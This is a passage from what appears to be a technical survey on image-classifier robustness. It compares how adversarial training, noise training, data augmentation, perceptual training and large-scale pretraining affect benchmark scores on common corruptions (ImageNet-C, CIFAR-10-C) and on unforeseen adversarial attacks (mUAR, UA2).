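$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}_{\|\rho\|_2=\sigma\sqrt{n}}\big[L(\theta,x+\rho,y)\big]$$

For a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.05, the sphere has a radius of 2.77. Training lowers the loss on this surface but doesn't constrain the loss inside it, where the clean image and its mildly noisy copies lie.

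Adversarial training minimises the largest loss in a ball around the image, which limits the loss everywhere else in the ball, including at the clean image. In Kireev's measurements, the adversarially trained network was not specialised to a particular noise level.

The worst-case objective may be only part of the reason. At small radii, Kireev and colleagues used a single-step attack, which always lands on the surface of the ball, so the network was never trained on perturbations inside it. They suggest that the size of the perturbations also matters. The best L2 radius for adversarial training was 0.1, while the noise patterns had an L2 norm about 28 times as large.

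Leaving half of each training batch clean mostly solves the problem. With the best σ for each scheme, this change raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0%. On ImageNet-100 it raised accuracy from 46.7%, which is below ordinary training, to 55.2%. Some overfitting remained, since the loss on ImageNet-100 images was about 1.6 times as high at σ = 0.2 as at 0.45. Adversarial training worked about equally well with and without clean images in the batch.

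Comparing adversarial training with noise training isn't fair, because Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions. Even so, adversarial training, which didn't train on the test corruptions, came within two points of noise training on CIFAR-10 at its best radius. On ImageNet-100, it fell about seven points short.

### Larger radii and unforeseen attacks

As the training radius grows, accuracy under unforeseen attacks keeps rising well after corruption accuracy has begun to fall. In Kaufmann and colleagues' 2023 measurements, an ordinary ResNet-50 has a UA2 of 1.6. L-infinity training raises it to 6.4 at a radius of 2/255, 7.9 at 4/255 and 10.0 at 8/255. L2 training raises it to 6.4 at a radius of 1, 12.2 at 3 and 13.9 at 5. At the largest radius of each, clean accuracy has fallen from 76.1% to about 55%.

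The 2019 edition of the benchmark, by Kang, Sun and colleagues, covers a wider range of radii and uses ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-100. The table gives the results of L-infinity training. The third column uses the same normalisation as mUAR.

| L-infinity radius | Clean accuracy (%) | Score under L-infinity attacks | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
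| 2/255 | 85.5 | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| 4/255 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

The mUAR peaks at training radii of 4/255 to 8/255 and then falls, while the score under L-infinity attacks keeps improving up to 16/255. Beyond the peak, a network gets better at resisting the attack it trains on but worse at resisting others. A developer who tested only with L-infinity attacks would pick the network trained at 16/255, although those trained at 4/255 or 8/255 resist unfamiliar attacks better.

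L2 training did better in 2019 too. Its mUAR reached 50.7 at a radius of 2,400 for pixel values from 0 to 255 (about 9.4 for values from 0 to 1), and was still 50.5 at twice that radius. Training against L2 and L-infinity attacks together took twice the computation and raised the best score only to 50.9. Networks trained directly on one of the six test attacks score much higher on that attack, above 80.

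In the 2023 results, the advantage of L2 training comes entirely from one attack. The L2-trained ResNet-50 has 39.7% accuracy under JPEG, compared with 6.9% for the network trained with L-infinity at 8/255. On the other seven attacks, they average 10.2% and 10.4%, respectively.

The best radius therefore differs greatly between the two scores. For corruptions on ImageNet-100, Kireev and colleagues searched L2 radii from 0.02 to 0.2, and the best was below the top of that range, at no more than 0.1. UA2 was still rising at a radius of 5, at least 50 times as large. The two experiments used different networks and numbers of categories, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

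A developer who wants some robustness to both corruptions and unforeseen attacks can start with a small radius. In 2019, L-infinity training at 1/255 raised mUAR from 14.0 to 30.7, more than half of the largest gain from L-infinity training, and lowered clean accuracy by only half a point. On CIFAR-10, Kireev and colleagues also found the best corruption accuracy for L-infinity training at 1/255. No one has reported both scores for the same ImageNet networks across this range of small radii, so the compromise is untested at full image size.

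### Fog, contrast and slow waves

Fog is a weak point of adversarial training in tests of both unforeseen attacks and common corruptions. In 2019, L2 training substantially improved robustness to every attack in mUAR except Fog. Networks can learn to withstand the Fog attack, since training on it gave 64.7% accuracy even at the largest attack size. On the random fog corruption, Kireev's L2 training at a radius of 0.1 lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 77.5%.

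Yin, Lopes and colleagues offered an explanation in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019). An image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves carry broad changes, such as a sky that gets lighter towards the horizon, and high-frequency waves carry fine detail, such as fur. Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training and training with Gaussian noise both improve robustness to corruptions concentrated in high frequencies, such as pixel noise, but reduce robustness to those concentrated in low frequencies, such as fog and low contrast.

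Kireev's results for individual corruptions agree with this in direction. At a radius of 0.1, accuracy fell on fog, contrast and brightness and rose on the other twelve corruptions. The three that got worse all act mainly on low spatial frequencies. The size of a corruption does not explain the drops well, because frost changes pixel values about as much as fog does, yet accuracy on frost rose by 6 points.

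The frequency explanation predicts the size of the losses less well. Brightness is about the lowest-frequency change possible, since it makes the whole picture lighter, and at the highest severity it moves pixel values further than fog. Yet the network lost only 1.3 points on brightness, compared with 11.0 on fog and 12.9 on contrast. Fog and low contrast also both shrink the differences between an object and its surroundings. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small differences, so the network may also ignore faint outlines. This would explain the large losses about as well as frequency does.

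The 2023 attacks give mixed evidence. Kaleidoscope adds broad patches of flat colour, which are mostly low-frequency, and adversarial training barely helps against it. A ResNet-50 reaches 0.7% accuracy with L-infinity training and 0.3% with L2 training. But adversarial training helps almost as little against Gabor, which covers the picture with fine texture. Accuracy rises from 0.9% to 1.2% with L-infinity training and to 2.5% with L2 training.

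Fog also makes ordinary adversarial attacks more damaging. Li and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks on corrupted pictures, using the L-infinity attack that the networks had been trained against. Accuracy under attack was on average 18 points lower on corrupted pictures than on uncorrupted ones, but 30 points lower in fog and 32 points lower at reduced contrast.

The loss on fog is partly avoidable. AdvProp, a method from 2020, trains on clean and adversarial images but keeps separate normalisation layers for each, and uses the layers for clean images at test time. In Kireev's tests it had 88.2% accuracy on fog, almost the same as ordinary training. But it was less robust to noise than L2 training, with 77.0% accuracy on Gaussian noise compared with 83.4%.

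UA2 leaves out Fog, so it does not reflect this weakness. Accuracy on ImageNet-C's fog and contrast images is worth checking in any adversarially trained model, even one with a high UA2.

### Noise that a network learns to make

Rusak and colleagues developed a method that lies between training on random noise and adversarial training. A small generator network learns to turn random numbers into the kind of noise that most raises the classifier's loss. It treats every pixel alike and does not take the image as input, so it can change the distribution of the noise but cannot tailor the noise to a particular image. The classifier trains on this noise while the generator keeps adapting. Half of each batch stays clean, and some of the rest uses noise from earlier versions of the generator so that the classifier stays robust to it.

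Learned noise is more harmful than Gaussian noise. The median length needed to make an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassify an image was 16.2 for learned noise and 39.0 for Gaussian noise. Noise that isn't tailored to the image is still far weaker than an adversarial attack. An L2 attack with a length of 0.12 cut the same network's accuracy from 75.2% to 41.1%.

The next table gives corruption and attack results, in per cent, for the same type of network under four kinds of training. The adversarially trained network is the one from the earlier comparison.

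| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without noise | L2 attack, 0.12 | L-infinity attack, 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.2 | 42.3 | 41.1 | 18.1 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 49.4 | 47.1 | 49.0 | 28.1 |
| Learned noise | 51.1 | 47.7 | 50.1 | 28.6 |
| Adversarial | 29.1 | 32.0 | 58.1 | 58.5 |

Training with either Gaussian or learned noise improves robustness to both corruptions and attacks, and neither lowers clean accuracy by more than a fraction of a point. With learned noise, accuracy on fog fell only from 46% to 44%. Learned noise beats well-tuned Gaussian noise by only 1.7 points on ImageNet-C, and by 0.6 points when the noise corruptions are excluded.

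The gains under attack look better than they are because the attacks are tiny, with an L-infinity limit of 0.001, about a sixteenth of the usual 4/255. Rusak and colleagues ran these tests to check that noise training did no harm. They did not present the training as a defence or test attacks like those in ImageNet-UA.

A variant of the generator that lets neighbouring pixels influence one another produces small blotches that look a little like snow. This variant raised accuracy on ImageNet-C's snow corruption from 36% to 39% but was slightly worse overall, at 50.4%.

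### Perceptual distances and variational regularisation

Lp limits match human vision poorly, since shifting a picture by one pixel can change many colour values a lot without making it look different. Perceptual adversarial training, which Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi introduced in 2021, instead limits changes using LPIPS, which passes the original and changed pictures through a neural network and measures how far apart their internal activations are at several layers.

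The method does well against unforeseen attacks but loses accuracy elsewhere. Li and colleagues compared sixteen CIFAR-10 defences, including a version of the method that measures distance with AlexNet. This version scored 15.4 points higher than ordinary PGD training under unforeseen attacks, but 7.5 points lower on shifted images. Two of the unforeseen attacks favour it.

Kireev and colleagues tested a faster version, Fast PAT, on corruptions. With a small radius on CIFAR-10, it scored 82.4% on average over the five severities, although the paper's main results list 80.6%. Both figures are well above the score for ordinary training. On ImageNet-100, they used a network that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained to resist attacks. It scored 45.2%, below an ordinary ResNet-18 (47.5%), but did better at the highest severity (29.1% against 25.4%). Kireev and colleagues say their best radii were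 much smaller than Laidlaw's because they were aiming at average-case corruptions rather than worst-case attacks.

They also proposed a faster method, relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT). It perturbs the network's internal activations directly, whether or not a real image could produce them, and needs only one attack step. Training on CIFAR-10 took 1.8 hours, compared with 9.4 hours for Fast PAT. RLAT scored 84.1% on CIFAR-10-C and 48.8% on corrupted ImageNet-100 images, slightly better than L2 training on both. Adding RLAT to AugMix, a data augmentation method, raised its CIFAR-10-C score from 86.6% to 88.5%.

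To test whether networks tuned for corruptions also gain robustness to attacks, Kireev and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 networks with the best corruption accuracy. L2 training, Fast PAT and RLAT all gave substantially better accuracy than ordinary training under L2 attacks, and RLAT was the most robust of them under a perceptual attack. The same training can therefore improve both kinds of robustness on CIFAR-10 at small radii, well below the attack sizes used in most adversarial benchmarks.

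Variational regularisation (VR) is designed more directly for unforeseen attacks. During adversarial training, it adds a penalty when two attacked copies of one image produce very different internal features. The idea is that if a network's features vary little under the known attack, they should also vary less under an unknown one.

Among the same sixteen defences, VR alone scored 3.1 points higher than ordinary PGD training under unforeseen attacks but 8.2 points lower on shifted images. Adding VR to perceptual training with AlexNet distances worked better, with a gain of 4.5 points under unforeseen attacks and a loss of only 0.3 on shifted images.

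VR is one of several methods that Li and colleagues highlight for exceeding the limit they predicted for ordinary adversarial training. Another is adaptive smoothing, from 2023, which mixes the outputs of an accurate network and an adversarially trained one. On CIFAR-10 it had 79.0% accuracy on shifted images and 46.7% under unforeseen attacks, compared with 76.0% and 35.8% for the network that ranked first under the usual L-infinity attack. Mixing two networks can make it harder for an attack to find a useful gradient, so the gain under unforeseen attacks needs to be confirmed with attacks designed for the mixture.

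## Data augmentation and the two scores

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy and can make training about ten times slower. Data augmentation, which alters or blends training images without attacking the network, usually reduces clean accuracy and slows training much less. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) calls augmentation a dominant approach to corruption robustness. Whether it also helps against unforeseen attacks depends on the augmentation and on which edition of ImageNet-UA the tester uses.

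### How the methods change an image

AugMix blends several lightly distorted copies of a photograph. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, describe these steps:

1. The software draws three chains of simple operations, such as rotating the picture or reducing its number of colour levels. Each chain has one to three operations, and their strengths are random.
2. It applies each chain to the original photograph, which gives three distorted copies.
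3. It averages the copies, using random weights that add up to one.
4. It blends the average with the original photograph in a random proportion.

If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the original's share in the last step is 0.4, the final picture is 40% original, 30% first copy, 18% second copy and 12% third copy. Long chains can make a picture unrecognisable, so AugMix gets its variety from mixing short ones.

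The software makes two such pictures for each photograph, and the training loss includes a penalty if the network responds differently to them:

$$L(p_{\mathrm{orig}}, y) + \lambda\, \mathrm{JS}(p_{\mathrm{orig}};\, p_{\mathrm{aug1}};\, p_{\mathrm{aug2}})$$

Each *p* is the list of probabilities the network assigns to the categories for one of the three pictures, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far the three lists are from their average and is zero when the lists are identical.

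Hendrycks and colleagues tested the parts separately on CIFAR-10-C. An ordinary network had an error rate of 26.9%. Applying one random chain to each image lowered it to 17.0%, mixing chains lowered it to 13.1%, and adding the penalty lowered it to 11.2%. They excluded operations that overlap with the test corruptions, including contrast and brightness changes, and used no noise or blur.

Mixup blends two photographs pixel by pixel and blends their labels in the same proportion, so a picture might count as 70% dog and 30% cat. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another and weights the two labels by area. Moex swaps the mean and spread of a network's internal features between two images and also mixes their labels.

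DeepAugment distorts a photograph by passing it through a neural network and disturbing the network's internal representation of the picture. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) describes the results as radically different from the usual geometric and camera-like changes.

*PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) mixes photographs with intricately structured pictures from a collection of 14,230 fractals and 4,700 feature visualisations, which are synthetic images that strongly activate particular neurons. It does this in up to four rounds per photograph, each time adding or multiplying in either one of these pictures or a distorted copy of the photograph, and the label stays the same.

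### Corruption and attack scores together

The next table pairs corruption scores with attack scores for ResNet-50 networks. The ImageNet-C error rates come from *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021). The UA2 scores and most of the mCE scores come from Kaufmann and colleagues, and the mCE for DeepAugment with AugMix comes from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020). The mUAR scores come from the 2019 edition of ImageNet-UA by Kang, Sun and colleagues. Stylized ImageNet, which repaints training images in other artistic styles, and Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to one square of each image, have only mUAR scores and scores in the first column. Dashes mark scores that these studies do not list.

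| Training | Error on ImageNet-C (%, lower is better) | mCE (lower is better) | mUAR, 2019 (higher is better) | UA2, 2023 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 76.7 | 13.2 | 1.6 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 52.4 | – | 14.6 | – |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | – | 16.2 | – |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 65.7 | 23.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 61.1 | – | 3.0 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 53.6 | – | 1.8 |
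| Mixup | – | 69.2 | – | 4.8 |
| CutMix | – | – | – | 6.0 |
| Moex | – | – | – | 6.0 |

Kaufmann and colleagues list the ordinary network's UA2 as 1.0 when they compare it with CutMix, Moex and DeepAugment with AugMix, but as 1.6 elsewhere. The 1.6 figure matches the network's accuracies under the eight attacks, and DeepAugment with AugMix improves on it by only 0.2 points.

Mixup, AugMix, DeepAugment, and DeepAugment with AugMix rank in opposite orders on mCE and UA2, with DeepAugment with AugMix having the best mCE and the worst UA2. If the two scores were unrelated, an exact reversal would occur one time in 24. The reversal is suggestive, but the four UA2 scores span only three points, whereas adversarial training raises UA2 by 8 to 12.

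In the 2019 scores, by contrast, Stylized ImageNet, Patch Gaussian and AugMix rank in the same order on corruptions and under attack. The corruption score still poorly predicts the size of the gain, since Patch Gaussian and AugMix have almost the same error on ImageNet-C but their mUAR scores differ by seven points.

CutMix improves robustness to unforeseen attacks but not to common corruptions, at least on small images. In the AugMix experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, its average error on CIFAR-10-C across four network designs was 30.3%, compared with 29.0% for ordinary training. Nearly two thirds of its UA2 gain comes from two attacks, Elastic (accuracy rises from 4.4% to 17.9%) and Wood (from 6.3% to 15.5%). It barely changes accuracy under JPEG or Kaleidoscope.

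Mixup, CutMix and Moex have the highest UA2 scores in the table. All three blend labels, which may raise UA2 in two ways. CutMix and Moex raise clean accuracy by 2.5 and 3.0 points, and networks with higher clean accuracy tend to have a higher UA2. Training on blended labels also makes a network less confident, which can leave PGD with a less useful gradient. If that happened here, a stronger attack would remove some of the gain.

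### Why AugMix looks stronger in the 2019 edition

AugMix adds ten points to mUAR but only 1.9 to UA2. The 2019 results for each attack show where the ten points come from:

| Training of ResNet-50 | L1 | Elastic | JPEG | Fog | Snow | Gabor | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.1 | 24.9 | 1.8 | 15.8 | 11.9 | 4.9 | 13.2 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 22.8 | 26.0 | 1.8 | 16.2 | 12.5 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
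| Patch Gaussian | 27.4 | 28.2 | 1.8 | 23.9 | 10.5 | 5.2 | 16.2 |
| AugMix | 34.3 | 38.8 | 1.8 | 28.6 | 24.7 | 11.1 | 23.2 |

The L1 and Fog attacks provide 45% of AugMix's gain, and neither counts towards UA2.

The range of attack sizes probably matters more. The 2019 score for each attack *A* covers six sizes:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}$$

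*M* is the model, and ATA is the best accuracy adversarial training against *A* reaches at size ε. Kang, Sun and colleagues chose the sizes from a range that starts with very mild attacks, where adversarial training keeps accuracy within about three points of clean accuracy.

In an invented example, adversarial training reaches 85, 80, 70, 60, 45 and 30% accuracy at the six sizes, which sum to 370. An ordinary network has 45% accuracy at the smallest size, 5% at the next and zero at the rest, so its score is 50/370, or 13.5. An augmented network with 65% and 20% at the two smallest sizes scores 85/370, or 23.0. The augmented network gains almost ten points, although both networks fail on every image at the four larger sizes. UA2 uses one size for each attack, and a benchmark that used only the fourth size here would score both networks at zero.

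The 2019 attacks were also easier to withstand. Each one pushed the network towards one randomly chosen wrong label, while the 2023 attacks only have to push it away from the right one. The 2019 test also limited the networks to 100 categories, which left fewer similar categories to confuse.

Much of the contrast between the two results comes from a difference in scale. AugMix multiplies mUAR by 1.8 and UA2 by 2.2, so its proportional gain is larger in 2023. Its improvement is about 27% of that from the best L2 adversarial training in the 2019 edition, and 15% in the 2023 edition. In both editions, AugMix gives some protection, mostly against mild attacks, but much less than adversarial training does.

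### PixMix alone and with adversarial training

On small images, the augmentations that work best against corruptions also work best against a weak attack. The PixMix experiments measured error rates on CIFAR-10-C and under a 20-step L-infinity PGD attack at 2/255, a quarter of the usual perturbation size for CIFAR-10.

| Training | Error on CIFAR-10-C (%) | Error under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.4 | 91.3 |
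| Cutout (hides one square of the image) | 25.9 | 96.0 |
| CutMix | 26.5 | 92.1 |
| AutoAugment | 22.2 | 95.1 |
| Mixup | 21.0 | 93.3 |
| AugMix, without the consistency penalty | 12.4 | 86.8 |
| PixMix | 9.5 | 82.1 |

AutoAugment searches for the combination of simple operations that gives the best accuracy. Across the seven networks, the correlation between the two scores is +0.86, but this is due to AugMix and PixMix. Without them it is −0.31, and five networks are too few to distinguish that from zero. Even PixMix, which cuts corruption errors by almost two thirds, misclassifies 82% of the attacked images. Hendrycks and colleagues left ImageNet out of this comparison because the attack reduced every method's accuracy there to zero.

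Kaufmann and colleagues then combined PixMix with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images. They tested the networks on the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-UA.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | UA2 on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8 | 7.4 |
| PixMix | 95.1 | 15.0 |
| Adversarial, 4/255 | 89.3 | 37.3 |
| Adversarial, 4/255, with PixMix | 91.4 | 45.1 |
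| Adversarial, 8/255 | 84.3 | 41.4 |
| Adversarial, 8/255, with PixMix | 87.1 | 47.4 |

PixMix raises UA2 by 7.6 points when added to ordinary training, by 7.8 when added to adversarial training at 4/255, and by 6.0 at 8/255. The gains from PixMix and adversarial training are almost additive, which suggests that the two methods protect against partly different weaknesses. Higher clean accuracy explains little of the gain from PixMix, which would be about one point at 4/255 if UA2 rose only in proportion to clean accuracy.

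The first 7.6 points are the least certain. The network trained with PixMix alone was a WideResNet-40-2, with about 2 million weights, and the adversarially trained ones were WideResNet-28-10s, with about 36 million. Larger networks generally have a higher UA2, so PixMix alone might have scored higher with the larger network. The other comparisons are fair because they use the same network design with and without PixMix.

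Networks trained with both PixMix and adversarial training at 4/255 score higher than plain adversarial training on clean accuracy and UA2. Kaufmann and colleagues do not report these networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. It would probably be good, because PixMix lowers corruption errors and, in Kireev's experiments, AugMix and a mild form of adversarial training worked better together than apart.

### Augmentations that resemble the test corruptions

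A training method can leave out every test corruption and still produce images that look like the corrupted ones. Mintun and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on overlaid copies of images that had been shifted or otherwise moved, without adding any blur. These networks did much better on motion blur than ordinarily trained ones, probably because several slightly shifted copies of an image look like a blurred one. Overlaying copies with changed colours gave no such gain.

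To measure the resemblance, they used a network with ordinary training as a judge. Let $\hat f(x)$ be the activations in its last hidden layer for an image *x*. The average shift that a distortion *t* causes in them represents that distortion:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big]$$

The minimal sample distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then the distance from the corruption's average shift to the closest of many sampled augmentations:

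$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}} = \min_{a}\ \big\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \big\|$$

Here *a* runs over 100,000 sampled augmentations and *c* over random draws of the corruption. The formula uses the closest augmentation instead of the average one because a network can learn from rare examples. In one test, the training images contained a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, and the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of them had it.

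Mintun and colleagues trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine simple image operations as data augmentation. They measured how far each corruption was, in a network's feature space, from the closest augmented images. The rank correlation between this distance and the error rate was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. Brightness was one of the exceptions.

They also built a new test set, ImageNet-C̄ (read "C-bar"), by choosing from 30 new corruptions the ten furthest from ImageNet-C by a similar measure. They set the strength of these corruptions so that an ordinary network would make about as many errors as on ImageNet-C. The table shows how much each method reduces error on each set, in percentage points, compared with ordinary training.

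| Training of ResNet-50 | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on dissimilar corruptions | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |
| Learned noise | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix do equally well on ImageNet-C, but Patch Gaussian loses almost all of its gain on the new set. ImageNet-C has three noise corruptions, and a fourth corruption, frosted glass blur, resembles noise because it shuffles pixels. The broader methods keep more than half of their gains. Five networks that don't rely mainly on augmentation did about as well on the new set as on ImageNet-C, or better, so the new set is not simply harder.

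The remaining gains are uneven. All the methods reduced error on blue noise, but hardly at all on two corruptions that scatter sparkles over the picture. Excluding blue noise and a checkerboard corruption, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have about the same error rates as ordinary training (57.3% and 57.2% against 57.4%).

The gains can disappear on images less like those in ImageNet-C. *ImageNet-D* (2024) tests classifiers on objects in images made by a diffusion model. Training with Stylized ImageNet, AugMix, learned noise or DeepAugment improves mCE, but on these images it did about as well as ordinary training or worse.

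### Whether resemblance also helps against attacks

The 2019 results only partly support the idea that each augmentation also helps most against the attacks it resembles. AugMix shifts and rotates pictures, and it gains 13.9 points under Elastic, which warps them. But it also gains 14.2 points under L1, which changes a small number of pixels by a lot, and 12.8 under both Fog and Snow, although none of its operations resembles these attacks. Patch Gaussian gains 7.3 points under L1, as its noise would suggest, but slightly more under Fog, and it does worse than ordinary training under Snow.

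CutMix also doesn't fit the idea that an augmentation helps most against attacks it resembles. Its pasted rectangles look more like Kaleidoscope's polygons than like the effects of Elastic or Wood, yet it barely improves robustness to Kaleidoscope. These comparisons rely on visual judgment, because Mintun and colleagues applied their distance measure to corruptions, not to attacks.

Resemblance may matter less for attacks. A network can do well on a corruption on average after seeing only occasional examples of it, but an attacker looks for the cases those examples missed. Laugros's networks, trained directly on ten common perturbations, did no better under attack than ordinary networks. An attack also has no fixed average image from which to measure distance, because the attacker makes different images for each network.

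Similarity between the augmentations and the test corruptions also does not explain why the corruption ranking and the UA2 ranking disagree. DeepAugment with AugMix has the largest gain on both ImageNet-C and the dissimilar corruptions. Much of its improvement is therefore real generalisation to unfamiliar random distortions, yet its UA2 is almost the same as an ordinary network's.

### Augmentation within adversarial training

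Adversarial training can also use augmented images, with the attack applied after the augmentation. Li and colleagues compared six augmentations in this setting on CIFAR-10, using a vision transformer and a WideResNet-34-10. The table gives percentages averaged over the two networks. Random cropping is the usual choice. TrivialAugment applies one random operation at a random strength, and IDBH is an augmentation designed for adversarial training.

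| Augmentation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on shifted pictures | Accuracy under unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 84.9 | 67.3 | 26.9 |
| Cutout | 85.5 | 67.8 | 28.4 |
| CutMix | 84.2 | 66.5 | 29.5 |
| TrivialAugment | 83.7 | 67.2 | 29.5 |
| AutoAugment | 85.3 | 68.0 | 30.0 |
| IDBH | 87.8 | 70.7 | 29.6 |

Every augmentation improved accuracy under unforeseen attacks, by 1.5 to 3.1 points. These gains are smaller than PixMix's, but they were measured on different attacks, including two Lp attacks. On shifted pictures, all five augmentations helped the WideResNet, but CutMix and TrivialAugment lowered the transformer's accuracy by about two points. IDBH gave the best overall result, with gains of 3.4 points on shifted pictures and 2.7 under unforeseen attacks.

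Li and colleagues also measured accuracy when an attacker starts from corrupted pictures. Augmentation generally helped there too, but most of the gain was what one would expect from the networks' higher accuracy under attack on ordinary test pictures. After accounting for that, only TrivialAugment did better than random cropping.

Networks trained with AutoAugment or IDBH lost unusually large amounts of accuracy when the attacker started from noisy images, unlike networks trained with the other augmentations. Li and colleagues suspect the cause is an image operation that only these two methods use, but they did not identify it. This loss is not visible in the average scores, so a developer who chose AutoAugment for its accuracy under unforeseen attacks would find it only by attacking noisy images.

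## Pretraining, model size and the two scores

The best models on both tests are large networks that learned from far more photographs than ImageNet contains. Their developers first pretrain them on a large collection of pictures to learn general visual features, then train them on the ImageNet categories. Pretraining is self-supervised if the network learns without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture.

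More data, self-supervision and more parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) usually come together. DINOv2, which had the best UA2 in 2023, learned from 142 million unlabelled images, according to *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026). The tested version also has about twelve times as many parameters as ResNet-50, so we can't tell which difference matters by comparing the two networks. Some experiments change fewer of these factors at once.

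### More data

In the 2019 edition of ImageNet-UA, Kang, Sun and colleagues tested two copies of ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50. One was trained only on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images. The other was first trained on about a billion photographs, with their hashtags as labels. The table gives their scores, with the much smaller ResNet-18 for comparison.

| Attack | ResNet-18 | ResNeXt-101 | ResNeXt-101, a billion images |
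|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13.5 | 20.7 | 28.3 |
| Elastic | 22.6 | 26.5 | 29.4 |
| JPEG | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Fog | 20.3 | 14.1 | 26.2 |
| Snow | 9.5 | 12.4 | 20.3 |
| Gabor | 4.2 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Average (mUAR) | 12.0 | 13.4 | 19.0 |

The extra images raised mUAR by 5.6 points, compared with 36.7 for the best L2 adversarial training and 10 for AugMix on a ResNet-50 without any extra images. Fog and Snow account for 60% of the gain from the extra images, possibly because a billion photographs must include many taken in real fog and snow. However, AugMix gained slightly more on Fog and much more on Snow without such pictures.

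Kang, Sun and colleagues contrasted this small gain with the large gains from more data on ImageNet-C and on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because ResNet-50 networks misclassify them. They cited Orhan (2019) for the large gains, which tested the same family of billion-image networks in *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*.

The 2023 results include a comparison with a smaller increase in data. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a convolutional network with 198 million parameters, had a UA2 of 19.1 after training on ImageNet alone and 19.2 after additional training on ImageNet-22K, which has about eleven times as many images. The difference is no larger than the typical variation between repeated evaluations of a ResNet-50, even though clean accuracy rose from 85.8% to 87.3%.

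Pretraining on ImageNet-22K improves corruption scores, but not by much. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), which introduced ConvNeXt, reports results for its base-sized network with and without the extra data. With it, mCE fell from 46.8 to 43.1, while accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 36.7% to 62.3%. Errors on clean images fell by 19%, but mCE fell by only 8%. The network with extra data also used larger images, 384 pixels wide instead of 224, so the data may not account for all of the improvement. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) likewise concluded that more pretraining data improves accuracy without necessarily improving robustness.

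Extra data helps more when the network also trains on attacks. Li and colleagues compared three copies of a WideResNet-70-16 with L-infinity adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

| Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on shifted pictures | Accuracy under the training attack | Accuracy under unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3 | 67.0 | 57.2 | 29.4 |
| Synthetic | 88.7 | 70.7 | 66.2 | 33.7 |
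| Real | 91.1 | 73.2 | 66.0 | 34.0 |

Extra images, whether real or synthetic, improved the results in every column. Accuracy under unforeseen attacks rose by 4 to 5 points, about half the gain under the training attack. Li and colleagues' fitted line predicts almost exactly this rise from the gain under the training attack. The actual rise exceeded the predicted one by 0.5 points with real images and by almost nothing with synthetic ones.

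Kaufmann and colleagues report a larger effect on the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-UA. A WideResNet-28-10 with adversarial training at 4/255 had a UA2 of 37.3. A network with the same design and training radius, trained on 50 million synthetic images, a thousand times the size of CIFAR-10's training set, reached 51.5. Clean accuracy rose from 89.3% to 92.4%, too little to explain the gain in UA2. The two networks came from different research groups, so other differences in training may explain part of the gain.

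### Self-supervised pretraining

Comparing ConvNeXt-V2 (2023) with ConvNeXt-V1 is close to a controlled test of self-supervision. The two have nearly the same design, and the versions that use only ImageNet were trained on the same photographs. The main addition in V2 is pretraining as a masked autoencoder, in which most of each picture is hidden and the network learns to reconstruct the missing parts. Kaufmann and colleagues compared the two versions at three sizes.

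| Parameters | V1 clean accuracy (%) | V2 clean accuracy (%) | V1 UA2 | V2 UA2 | Gain in UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 million | 82.1 | 83.0 | 5.1 | 9.8 | 4.7 |
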